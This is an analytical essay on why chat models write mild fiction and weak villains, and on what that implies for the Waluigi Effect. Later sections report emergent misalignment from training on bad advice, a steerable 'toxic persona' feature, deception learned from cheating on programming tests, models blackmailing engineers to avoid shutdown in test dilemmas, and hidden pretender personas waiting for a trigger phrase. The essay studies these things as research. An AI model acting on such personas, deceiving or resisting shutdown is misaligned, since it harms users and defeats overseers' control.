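Sharpening doesn't always lead to gentle stories. Zhang and colleagues also print three stories that a model wrote from the opening "He was still in the building." All three are about a detective hunting a suspect, and one has a body and a chalk outline. A penalty on dark content should have steered the model away from crime, whereas a sharpened model would write about crime if that was the most typical reading of the opening. Three examples are only an illustration, but they suggest that whether the typical story is dark can depend on the prompt.

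### Why sharpening should have increased conflict

The results for Olmo 3 are hard to explain by sharpening. When the base model continued *New Yorker* stories, conflict was the most common emotion label, at about 47 percent of sentences. Sharpening that distribution by cubing each emotion's share and renormalizing would raise conflict to about 74 percent, but after post-training it was under 8 percent.

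These numbers make the objection look stronger than it is, partly because the base model's long sentences may have inflated its conflict score. In the two amateur collections, conflict was well behind surprise and curiosity even before post-training, so sharpening could have reduced it there. Sharpening could also favour neutral sentences even if angry ones were more common as a group, because a quarrel can take thousands of forms, each individually unlikely, while a neutral sentence such as "She closed the door" may be likely in many stories.

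A more serious difficulty is that most of the fall in conflict came with supervised fine-tuning, but most of the narrowing came later. Li and colleagues measured how much the model's five continuations of the same opening differed in style. This variation was still 83 percent of the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and about 40 percent after preference optimisation. If sharpening had removed the conflict, conflict and variation should have fallen together. Variation between continuations of different openings did drop sharply in the first stage, but the base model's variation was probably inflated by its tendency to drift into other kinds of text.

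Other research also places most of the narrowing at the later stage, preference optimisation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can reduce or increase the variety of a model's answers, depending on the model and the data, whereas preference optimisation tends to reduce it. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) review earlier studies that reached a similar conclusion about preference optimisation.

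Imitation may be a simpler cause of the conflict lost in the first stage. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the example answers, and if they contain little anger, Olmo 3 will learn to write little anger, even without a penalty or sharpening. This would explain how mildness passes from one chat model to the next, but not how the earlier model became mild.

Sharpening also doesn't easily explain how the emotions changed at the preference stage. Before that stage, surprise and curiosity were nearly three times as common as sadness, so simple sharpening should have widened the gap. Instead, surprise fell by about half and sadness rose slightly. A penalty on harm doesn't explain this any better, since curiosity is harmless and sadness is dark. The training seems to have rewarded calm narration, perhaps because the larger model that wrote many of the chosen answers narrates calmly.

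### What the lighthouse stories reveal

The best-documented case of narrowing in fiction comes from Hamilton and Mimno. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small Olmo 3 model for a story, giving each model five slightly different prompts 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words. These were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations, such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and the word "lighthouse".

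These habits don't come from human fiction. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary books, and it was also rare in the web fiction that Olmo 3 was trained on. The stories in Olmo 3's post-training data used it more often, about 53 times per million words, but the models' own stories used it more than 2,400 times per million.

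Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in that post-training data, of which only 3,053 (just under 4 percent) contained any of the 11 words. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0 percent in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0 percent in preference optimisation and 10.9 percent in reinforcement learning. The later stages contain far fewer stories, so a small set of examples may have had a large influence.

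Sharpening can turn a small minority into a majority if its members are very alike. Suppose that 4 of every 100 stories are identical and the other 96 are all different. The repeated story has a probability of 4 percent and each of the others 1 percent. With a γ of 3, the repeated story's share rises to

0.04³ / (0.04³ + 96 × 0.01³) = 0.40

The same formula that reduced unhappy endings from 24 to 3 percent raises this story's share from 4 to 40 percent. If one kind of gentle story is especially uniform, it could crowd out dark stories even if training does not penalize darkness. The real lighthouse stories fit this explanation only partly, because they did not form a single group in the training data and some were fan fiction or toilet humour.

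The prompt may matter as much as sharpening. Three-quarters of the stories in the post-training data come from WildChat or datasets based on it, and real users often specify the characters and events they want, which "Write a story" does not. Lighthouses might be much more common among the training stories that answer vague requests. If so, the model is copying those stories more closely than the overall 4 percent suggests.

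Hamilton and Mimno showed where the words are most concentrated and that frequency alone can't explain the output. They did not retrain Olmo without the 3,053 stories, so they have not shown that those stories cause the model to write about lighthouses. Where the data contained a chosen and a rejected answer, they counted only the chosen one. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, training on the comparison would not have made the model more likely to mention them.

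The researchers found a good deal of adult content and crude humour in the stories in the post-training data, though Olmo 3 rarely writes either. They conjecture, as a question for future research, that training may steer models towards the stories that are safest for work, and away from adult material and copyrighted characters. This would help explain why lighthouse keepers appear so often, but a model asked only for "a story" has little reason to write erotica even without a penalty. Adult content is also a poor measure of darkness, since a story about a man who poisons his brother may have no adult content. The study did not count villains or unhappy endings.

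The sources of the lighthouse stories give the conjecture mixed support. WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, has the highest concentration, 22.8 percent, but it supplied only 101 stories. A much larger set of 1,650 stories, meant to teach models to follow several instructions at once, has a concentration of 20.4 percent.

Character names are cleaner evidence that a model's output can narrow for reasons other than a penalty on harm, because unusual names are harmless. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 percent of the time on average. When the researchers banned the most overused names, the models began to overuse others. If endings follow the same pattern, banning one tidy ending may produce another.

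### Experiments that change the training data

To test the effect of a penalty on harm directly, researchers would have to change the safety data or the reward and measure how the model's fiction changes. The experiments by Tang and colleagues come closest, but they measured benchmark scores for role-playing and safety, not changes in stories.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained on role-playing dialogue, with the share from villains varied between 0 and 50 percent. As the share rose, the model got better at knowing its characters, matching their style and handling negative social behaviour, but worse at avoiding offensive and biased content. Training on more villain dialogue therefore seems to improve role-play, as we would expect if the model had not learned enough about villains before. But the dialogue might also have restored an ability that earlier training had suppressed, and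 the experiment did not vary the amount of safety data.

Another experiment comes closer to testing the penalty. Tang and colleagues took 4,886 samples involving villains, generated 20 replies to each, and continued training the model on the replies that a safety reward model rated highly enough. By the study's measures, the model became safer and lost very little of its role-playing ability, which suggests that villains can become less offensive without becoming much less convincing. The result may not carry over to ordinary safety training, because the method also has the model set targets for safety and acting before each reply.

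They also found that DPO and two similar methods raised role-playing scores above those from supervised fine-tuning, but reduced safety. Preference optimisation therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at role-playing, and its effect presumably depends on which answers the training rewards. They also report a trade-off between safety and role-playing across nine existing models, but this comparison is less informative because they converted the two scores into shares that add up to one, so one share had to fall whenever the other rose.

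For Olmo, the strongest sign of a penalty is still that Jun and colleagues saw the gap between moral and immoral characters widen during preference optimisation. The share of safety prompts also rises at that stage, but a general preference for agreeable answers could also widen the gap.

The most direct test would be to train one base model twice, with and without the safety data, and compare the villains and story arcs in the two versions' fiction. A third version could keep the safety data but use only preference pairs whose two answers were equally likely before training. This would remove most of the typicality bias but keep any penalty on harm. Olmo's published data would make this comparison possible, but nobody appears to have published it.

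### Which cause fits which finding

The table compares the three causes with the main findings about fiction and role-play.

| Finding | Penalty on harm | Sharpening | Weak prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models repeat names, jokes and settings | Does not explain it | Fits well | Does not explain it |
| GPT-4 wrote few unhappy endings | Fits | Fits the total but not the separate arcs | Unlikely, unless its base model also avoided them |
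| Olmo wrote less conflict after supervised fine-tuning | Possible | Fits poorly, because most narrowing came later | Fits poorly |
| Olmo's immoral characters fell further behind during preference optimisation | Fits | Possible, if heroes are more typical | Fits poorly |
| Models play egoists almost as badly as villains | Fits poorly, unless training also discourages selfishness | Unclear | Fits only if such characters are hard to learn, not just rare |
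| Different kinds of villain come out alike | Explains part of it | Fits | Fits |

Sharpening is the best-supported cause of sameness, but it is doubtful that it explains the loss of darkness, because it favours whatever is typical for a given prompt, and that may itself be dark, such as a murder investigation. A penalty on harm fits the decline in immoral characters at the preference stage, although no experiment has isolated its effect. The weak-prior account is most convincing for the quality of villains, especially models' failure to distinguish one kind from another, and least convincing for endings and conflict. Imitation of another chat model's answers may explain Olmo's largest loss of conflict better than any of these three.

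## Whether dark material can be brought back

If the suppression account is right, a small intervention, such as an extra sentence in the prompt or a little further training, should restore dark material. If the weak-prior account is right, restoring it should require something new, such as training on many more novels or a detailed plan from someone who knows how dark stories work.

Neither success nor failure at bringing dark material back shows on its own whether the model could already write it. Suppose a chat model writes a clumsy poisoner. The user rewrites the prompt to explain whom she lies to, what each victim believes and when she strikes, and the next version is excellent. The model may have had the ability all along, or the user may have done the difficult part. If the new prompt also fails, a better one might still have worked. Results from training on novels are also ambiguous,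 because the training can weaken an assistant's habits and teach new skills at the same time. The most informative interventions add very little, since whatever they bring out must mostly have been in the model already.

### Requests for unhappy plots

After finding that GPT-4 rarely used unhappy story arcs, Tian and colleagues asked it for particular ones. The prompt specified the arc, the number of major rises and falls, and the protagonist's situation at the beginning and end. On average, GPT-4 produced the requested arc 54 percent of the time.

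| Requested arc | Ending | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a Hole | High | 71% |
| Icarus | Low | 67% |
| Oedipus | Low | 64% |
| Rags to Riches | High | 57% |
| Double Man in a Hole | High | 54% |
| Riches to Rags | Low | 33% |
| Cinderella | High | 33% |

In Tian and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 produced the three story arcs that end low about as reliably as the four that end high, with average success rates of 55 and 54 percent. They conclude that it struggles with negative plots such as Riches to Rags, but it seems to have had more trouble with particular shapes than with unhappy endings. Only 1.7 percent of its plots followed the Oedipus arc when no arc was requested, yet it produced that arc in 64 percent of attempts on request. We would expect this gap if the happy endings were mostly a default.

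The 33 percent for Riches to Rags may understate how often GPT-4 wrote an unhappy ending. If the protagonist rose briefly before the fall, the plot would count as Icarus, and so as a failure, even though it ended just as badly. Some failures may also be disagreements about labels. When several readers classified the same synopsis, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

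One of the requested plots ends with a man called Tom in a burning manor, where a woman in white seems to be guiding him out but is leading him to his death. A reader who didn't know how the researchers had prompted the model called this "a neat little twist" and said that other AI stories tended to be extremely positive. Requests for specific arcs also made sets of stories more varied. Readers judged these sets more diverse overall in 68 percent of comparisons, and judged sets written without such requests more diverse in 23 percent.

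These prompts told GPT-4 how the protagonist would end up, so it only had to come up with the events that led there. The results show that it could write a ruined protagonist, at least in a synopsis, but not how well it could write the character who ruins him.

Another experiment varied how GPT-4's stories were planned. In the basic version, GPT-4 wrote an outline and expanded it into a story. In the second, it also had to mark the point of no return, the major setback and the climax in its outline, using definitions the researchers supplied. In the third, the researchers replaced its setback and climax with ones by human authors. Readers then ranked the three versions of each story.

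| Version | Ranked most suspenseful | Ranked most emotional | Ranked best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 7.9% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4's own turning points | 48.3% | 39.3% | 43.8% |
| Human turning points | 46.1% | 48.3% | 44.9% |

Human-written setbacks made the stories more emotional but no more suspenseful than GPT-4's own setbacks did, which suggests that GPT-4 can invent good ones. The human setbacks may have helped less than they could have because they sometimes clashed with the rest of the plot and made it illogical. Still, a few definitions and an instruction to plan produced a gain of 40 percentage points in suspense. However, a setback can be a flood or a lost job, and Tian and colleagues did not count how many involved deliberate harm or how many protagonists never recovered.

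### Borrowing the structure of published stories

Sui and colleagues gave newer models more help, using a procedure with three steps:

1. A language model takes a published story and breaks it into seven scenes. For each, it describes the action, the narrative technique and what makes the scene memorable.
2. The model adapts this list to a new story idea. The plan states what each scene reveals or withholds, where its tension comes from and how the stakes rise.
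3. The model writes the story from the plan.

They tested the procedure on 32 prompts with the 100-Endings measure. The table shows the late no-rate (the share of wrong predictions over the last fifth of a story) and how much of the gap to the *New Yorker*'s rate of 0.607 the procedure closed.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the procedure | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.137 | 0.340 | 43% |
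| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.443 | 41% |

All three gains are statistically significant. The models became less predictable, and their stories' scores on EQ-Bench, the creative-writing test, did not change significantly.

The human check of the measure gives some reason for caution. It used six stories, three of them written with the procedure. When Sui and colleagues estimated the no-rates from the human readers' verdicts instead of the judge model's, the ordinary stories stayed at 0.67, but those written with the procedure fell from 0.69 to 0.58. The judge may have missed some correct predictions about the more elaborately plotted stories. On the readers' five-point scale for tension, the highest-rated story (4.8) and the lowest-rated (1.4) both came from the procedure, and the two groups averaged 2.8 and 2.7. The six stories were chosen to cover a wide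 range of scores, so they are not a fair sample of what the procedure produces, and the gain in the full set may be real.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from what the models had already learned. The first step supplied the full text of a *New Yorker* story in some cases and only the title of a famous story in others ("The Lottery", "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" or "The Yellow Wallpaper"). Given only a title, the model had to rely on what it had learned about how the story worked. A model that can produce a useful plan that way has already learned a good deal about dark fiction. But Sui and colleagues have not yet tested the steps separately, so the gain could come mainly from detailed planning.

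All three famous stories are dark. Villagers stone a neighbour to death, a city's happiness depends on one child's misery, and a confined woman loses her mind. Plots adapted from them may also have become darker, but Sui and colleagues measured only predictability. None of the three depends on a scheming villain, so even a faithful adaptation might not need one.

### Training on novels

Further training changes the model itself, which a prompt does not. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) trained GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors. They started from the chat model, so any improvement shows what was still possible after post-training.

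Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. Readers compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The expert readers, who were the same 28 writers, preferred the human passages by odds of about six to one for style and eight to one for quality.

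For 30 of the authors, the researchers then trained a separate version of GPT-4o on each one's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage, and trained each version to write the passages from their descriptions. The experts now had an estimated 74 percent chance of choosing the machine's version for style and 58 percent for quality. A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports a similar reversal. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7 percent of cases when the models had only a prompt, but machine writing in 62 percent after the models were trained on the authors' books.

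The amount of training text made almost no difference. Judging by the reported costs, each author's books came to between about 1 million and 11 million tokens, and models trained on the most text did no better than those trained on the least. If the training had mainly taught GPT-4o how to write, more text should have helped. The result fits better with the training having redirected an ability GPT-4o already had. But even a million tokens is a lot of fiction, and the benefit of more examples may level off before that point.

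Much of the change was in style. A machine-writing detector flagged 97 percent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 percent of those from trained models. Clichés partly explained why experts disliked the flagged passages, but this effect disappeared after training.

General readers, unlike the experts, already preferred the prompted models' passages for quality, with odds of 1.82 to one. If the people who rate answers during post-training have similar tastes, their ratings would reinforce the style the experts disliked.

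Chakrabarty and colleagues did not measure villains or dark turns. They also told the model what happened in each passage, so it never had to choose between a murder and a reconciliation. A model trained this way might write a murder in the style of a Nobel laureate and still avoid murders when it chooses the plot.

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter base version of Ministral 3 on about 6,000 public-domain books. They chose a base model over a chat model because, they argue, assistant training teaches a model to be honest and direct, while fiction needs characters who lie and narrators who mislead. The model learned to expand a short request into a plan for the whole book, then into plans for chapters and scenes, and finally into the original text.

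They tested it on 360 requests for modern fiction, using seven measures of how well a first chapter works. A language model extracted the relevant facts from each chapter, and fixed rules decided whether the chapter passed. The new model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven measures and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. The most relevant measure here is whether the chapter left an important mystery open, which 32.2 percent of the new model's chapters did, compared with less than 8 percent for each of the two chat models.

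This matches the tidiness that other researchers found in chat models' stories, but it doesn't show that assistant training causes it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ from the new model in size, training text and much else. A fairer test would train the chat version of Ministral 3 on the same books. The base version had also had some assistant training. Even after the training on books, it could solve about half the problems in a school-level maths test when prompted with instructions, which surprised the researchers. The training also used roughly 650 million tokens of books and plans, which is a lot, and may have taught the model skills it never had.

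None of the seven measures concerns villains, and a first chapter can't show how a story ends. One measure bears indirectly on villains because it tests whether a character's goal continues to shape events throughout the chapter. Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than the book-trained model. Jun and colleagues found that a role-playing model's fidelity suffers most on an immoral character's goals and beliefs. If Claude can sustain an ordinary protagonist's goal for a whole chapter, then the strongest models, at least, probably don't fail with villains because of a general inability to keep track of goals.

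### A hostile persona from bad advice

Researchers studying a different problem found that far smaller interventions can bring out a malicious character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect.

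Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on each set, asked it 44 unrelated questions, and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only wrong answers made the model malicious, and every set of wrong answers did. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

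Bad advice about brakes doesn't mention bank robbers, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned earlier. But the wrong answers came from a model told to write them, so they might carry traces of a malicious character that the new model then copied. Wang and colleagues addressed this objection by using reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning. The training gave it no example answers, only a higher score for worse advice. A score carries much less information than a written answer, but the model still became broadly malicious. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

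The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 small steps on secure code. The share of malicious answers fell to 0.1 percent. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. The speed of both changes suggests that training mostly adjusted how strongly the model relied on a character it already had, since we would expect a malicious character built from nothing to take longer to remove.

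Safety training does not seem to be what suppresses this character. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o whose training left out refusals and taught it to answer every request. Before this model was trained on bad advice, 7 percent of its answers counted as malicious, but these came from a few narrow areas, so leaving out safety training had not made it malicious in general. After training on bad advice, it became about as malicious as the ordinary version. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the versions without safety training became more malicious than the ordinary ones, so safety training may offer some protection there. If something in post-training does suppress the character, ordinary training as a helpful assistant may be enough.

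### A feature for morally questionable characters

Wang and colleagues also looked for this character inside the model. As a language model reads each token, it represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks the activations h into a sum of simpler patterns:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

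Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that direction at the current token, and b is a constant. This autoencoder had about 2.1 million directions but could use only 64 for any one token. This restriction makes it more likely that each direction, called a feature, corresponds to something a person can recognise.

They trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's base model, then applied it to the chat model before and after training on bad advice. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested each one by steering. To steer a model, they added a multiple s of a feature's direction to the activations while it wrote:

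h′ = h + s × d

Wang and colleagues increased s as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent or less. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", had the strongest effect on malicious behaviour. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had fired on. Adding it to the original chat model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the models trained on bad advice made them less malicious.

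Several of the other nine features that best controlled malicious behaviour also relate to fiction. One is active on sarcastic characters in stories. Another is active on conflict in fan fiction, and its most closely associated words include "punish", "creepy" and "sinister".

The feature's direction came from the base model, before any assistant training, and the chat model still responded to it. Post-training had therefore left the pattern in place and connected to the model's output, though the chat model seldom used it when answering ordinary questions. Steering involves no training and no examples of villains, so the malicious answers had to come from what the model had already learned. This is the best evidence so far that post-training can hold back a bad character without removing it. It is also relevant to Nardo's claim that a good persona makes its opposite easier to call up.

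Training on bad advice also appears to use this feature directly. When Wang and colleagues turned it up in the original chat model, the model became better at predicting the wrong answers in every set of bad advice, and worse at predicting the correct answers in almost every set of good advice. Training rewards better prediction, so training on bad advice favors turning the feature up from the start.

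The steering experiment shows only that the base model had learned to represent villains. None of this shows that it had a strong tendency to write them, because a feature can work well and still rarely be active.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines features whose activity fell after training on bad advice. Turning some of these back up made the malicious models behave well again, as we would expect if the features normally suppress the malicious character. But turning the same features down in the original model had less effect. Many of those that best restored good behavior had only a limited ability to make the model malicious. Weakening the assistant therefore doesn't seem to be enough, at least when done one feature at a time. The model may also need something that activates the malicious character.

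### From a hostile voice to a convincing villain

Wang and colleagues describe the steered model as sounding like "a comically evil character". When a user offered it one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. When a user asked it to design a religion, its design included ritual sacrifice and a way to keep people subservient. A villain in a novel who revealed his aims this openly would fool nobody. A man who planned to take over a village church would be more likely to gain people's trust first, for example by offering to repair the roof.

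The steered answers resemble the shouting match that Claude wrote for two schemers in Yi and colleagues' test. Claude could evidently write hostility there without steering, so a feature that produces more of it may not help with the harder part of the role.

Deceit seems to depend partly on other features. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. It scored zero on the main test of malice but became more deceptive, for instance by more often giving a confident answer to a question that required a tool it didn't have. One of the features that had become more active responds to conversations in which one character lies to another. Adding this feature to the original model increased the false answers, while adding the toxic persona feature did not. So the chat model also had a usable representation of lying, separate from the one for open malice.

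Pretending to have used a calculator is still much simpler than a fictional schemer's deceptions. Steering a model along a single direction might make it more willing to write lies without making it better at planning them. Wang and colleagues tested their steered models on questions from users, not stories, so the effect on character fidelity is unknown.

In the closest test with fictional characters, Jun and colleagues strengthened the immoral parts of a profile. This raised fidelity scores without further training, so the models could play immoral characters better than they did by default.

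## What the evidence says about the inverted-persona claim

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo argued that stories pull a model toward villains and that a character who turns bad tends to stay bad. If both are true, dark turns should build up as a text gets longer. Suppose that a well-behaved character has a 2 percent chance of turning bad on each turn of a conversation and never turns back. The chance that it has turned bad within n turns is

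1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

This comes to 18 percent after 10 turns, 64 percent after 50 and 87 percent after 100.

The film synopses that Tian and colleagues studied averaged about 38 sentences. If each sentence had a 2 percent chance of introducing such a turn, 54 percent of GPT-4's synopses would contain one. But GPT-4's synopses grew more positive toward the end, relative to the human ones, and only 3 percent had the Riches to Rags or Oedipus arc. If GPT-4 had learned Nardo's patterns from human fiction and exaggerated them, its stories should have ended more darkly than people's do.

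Most of the build-up depends on flips being permanent. If a bad character has a 10 percent chance of reforming on each turn, the share of characters who are bad after n turns is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) × (1 − 0.88ⁿ)

which levels off at about 17 percent. The flip rate matters too. With permanent flips at a rate of one per 1,000 sentences, about 4 percent of the synopses would contain one, which is too few to notice, but so would 63 percent of conversations that ran to 1,000 sentences. GPT-4's synopses are therefore good evidence against frequent, permanent flips in fiction and almost no evidence about rare ones.

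### What a mild story leaves open

Nardo was mainly concerned with the assistant's own persona under pressure from a user, not with the plots it writes. A model writing a synopsis is in the position of an author, and one of Nardo's readers pointed out that authors are less likely than characters to reveal wicked plans or turn into evil versions of themselves.

Marks and colleagues describe a version of the worry that connects the two. A model might treat a whole conversation as a story in which the assistant is a character, and the story might resemble *Breaking Bad*, whose hero starts out decent and becomes corrupt. Such an assistant would not be hiding anything, because the change would come from the plot and not from its own intentions. To test for this, researchers would have to follow an assistant through long conversations rather than ask it for a story about a corrupt assistant.

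The author and the assistant are not completely separate, though. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. When the model continued the message, the coin favoured the task it liked 88 percent of the time and the task it disliked 1 percent of the time. Its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The assistant's preferences apparently affected text written in the user's voice. A similar effect could make the model's narrators mild, in which case a mild narrator would indicate how strong the assistant persona is, not whether the model could easily adopt an opposite persona.

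If post-training discourages villains, chat models will write bland stories whether or not a villain is easy to elicit, so those stories would be weak evidence against Nardo's inverted-persona claim. Wang and colleagues, for example, could make GPT-4o malicious by strengthening one internal feature, although the model seldom behaves that way by default.

Playing a villain badly doesn't show that a model can't behave badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. A model can write a blackmail letter without the consistent voice and hidden motives that Moral RolePlay rewards. Adversarial role-play can also get chat models to produce hostile characters. But these results don't show that training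 a model to be good made the bad behaviour easier to elicit, which is also part of the inverted-persona claim.

### How each part of the essay fares

The fiction experiments do not test Nardo's claim that models predict characters will break stated rules, because none of them put a prohibition into a story and measured how often a character defied it. A simple test would have a base model and its chat version each continue two openings that differ only in whether an innkeeper forbids his guests to open the cellar.

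The evidence gives less support to the claim that a good character makes its opposite easy to specify, at least as a claim about quality. If a model needed only to reverse a few traits, it should have played the reversed characters in Jun and colleagues' test about as well as the originals. It played the ones made immoral much worse, and the awkwardness of the rewritten profiles seems to explain only part of the drop.

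*thoughts on the waluigi effect* distinguishes how probable a model's waluigis are from how competent they are at being bad. This result shows poor acting, which is evidence about competence. A clumsy waluigi might still be very easy to elicit, and the feature that Wang and colleagues found suggests that a crude hostile voice is. But the feature's direction came from the base model, so the voice may have been just as easy to elicit before anyone trained an assistant. Nardo's claim holds only if that training made waluigis easier to elicit, and none of these experiments measured ease of elicitation before and after it.

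The fiction evidence moderately weakens the idea that a model's heroes will come with contrasting villains. Chat models' tidy plots leave less room for such villains, but nobody has counted the antagonists. In human fiction, strong heroes may also be paired with strong villains less consistently than Nardo's example of *101 Dalmatians* suggests. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* roughly scores several works out of ten for good and evil. *The Lord of the Rings* gets ten for both, *Game of Thrones* gets eight for evil and two for good, and many children's stories get one for evil and seven for good. These scores are one person's impressions, but they show how a model could learn kind characters from stories with almost no evil.

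The fiction evidence most weakens the claim that flips are permanent. Nardo's main support for this claim was a collection of conversations in which Nardo saw Bing's chatbot, Sydney, turn rude or rebellious but never become friendly again. But people probably shared those conversations because they had gone wrong, and many may have stopped at the worst moment. Fiction also has plenty of characters who seem rude but are kind underneath, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*.

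### How much bland stories should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows why the same stories can count heavily against one part of the essay and hardly at all against another:

new odds = old odds × P(bland stories if the claim is true) / P(bland stories if it is false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of one means the stories are no evidence either way. All the probabilities in this table are assumed for illustration, and each claim starts at 50 percent.

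| Claim | Bland stories if true (assumed) | Bland stories if false (assumed) | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in chat models' stories often turn bad and stay bad | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Heroes in chat models' stories bring contrasting villains with them | 30% | 60% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Training a good assistant makes a bad one easier to elicit | 55% | 60% | 0.92 | 48% |

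The first claim directly predicts dark endings, so bland stories would be surprising if it were true. The second predicts villains but not that they win, so the stories could still end happily. The third predicts what happens when someone tries to bring out a different persona. Post-training could make default stories bland whether or not the third claim is true, so the two probabilities in that row are nearly equal.

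Someone who doubts that post-training affects plots much should see a larger difference. Lowering the 55 percent to 40 would reduce the third claim's new probability to 40 percent. Multiplying the three ratios to judge the essay as a whole would be a mistake, because the claims overlap and the evidence for each row comes from the same stories.

### Whether training removes the pretenders

Evidence from fiction cannot test Nardo's claims about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nardo's first argument was that a villain pretending to be good gives the answers that raters want, so training will favour both the villain and the sincere character. One reader objected that a pretender is still more likely than a sincere character to give a bad answer, and that training therefore selects against the pretender.

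How strongly it does so depends on how often the pretender slips. As a simplification, treat training as repeatedly weighing the two characters by their chances of giving an approved answer. If the sincere character always gives one and the pretender does so 99 percent of the time, 1,000 rated answers multiply the pretender's relative weight by

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Training does not penalize a waluigi that never breaks character. In the discussion of the essay, Nardo suggested that training had already removed the waluigis that break character at random, leaving deceptive ones that each wait for a different phrase. This answers the objection, but such a waluigi would show no sign of existing until someone happened to use its phrase.

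Nardo also cited experiments by Perez and colleagues, in which worrying statements, such as a wish not to be shut down, generally became more common with larger models and more training from human feedback. This is concerning but not clearly an inversion, because the opposite of a helpful assistant is an unhelpful one, and an assistant could want to keep running so that it can keep helping.

The remaining argument came from Janus, a writer on language models who had found preliminary signs that this training makes a model more likely to fall into states it rarely leaves. Chat models' fiction supports the general idea, but Hamilton and Mimno found that the models habitually wrote about lighthouse keepers, not villains. Nardo accepted that a model can get stuck in states unrelated to waluigis, such as repeating one word forever.

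According to the essay, if its theory was correct, training from human feedback was "an irreparably inadequate solution" to making AI safe. That follows only if hidden pretenders exist, survive training and cause serious harm when they appear. Sydney's behaviour is weak evidence for this, both because its developers may have trained it badly and because ChatGPT became harder to provoke as its training continued.

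### What the formal model proves

Lee and colleagues turned part of the essay into a theorem about a model made of weighted components. They assume a finite set of possible outputs at a single step and components that stay fixed while their weights change. They also assume that the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. Component i counts as opposed to Luigi when

Σ P(o) × v_i(o) × v_Luigi(o) < 0

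where P(o) is the whole model's probability of output o, and each v is a component's log-probability profile. The sum is negative when a component tends to favour the outputs that Luigi avoids.

The argument depends mostly on the requirement that the whole model stay close to its original behaviour. Lee and colleagues justify this requirement in two ways. First, they show that a blend that benefits every component, by a measure they define, still does so after sufficiently small changes. Second, they note that developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier version during fine-tuning.

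An invented example shows how the compensation works. Three components lie on a line from hostile to kind, with Waluigi at −1, a mild helper at +0.5 and Luigi at +1. Training adds 0.03 to Luigi's weight but must leave the model's weighted average position on the line unchanged. Because the weights must still add up to one, the other two must fall by 0.03 in total, and their changes must also cancel the 0.03 that Luigi adds to the average. The only solution is for the helper to lose 0.04 and Waluigi to gain 0.01.

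If the helper is instead at +1.5, and so is kinder than Luigi, the helper loses 0.024 and Waluigi loses 0.006. Whether the villain grows therefore depends on which other characters the model contains, and the theorem cannot identify those characters for a real model.

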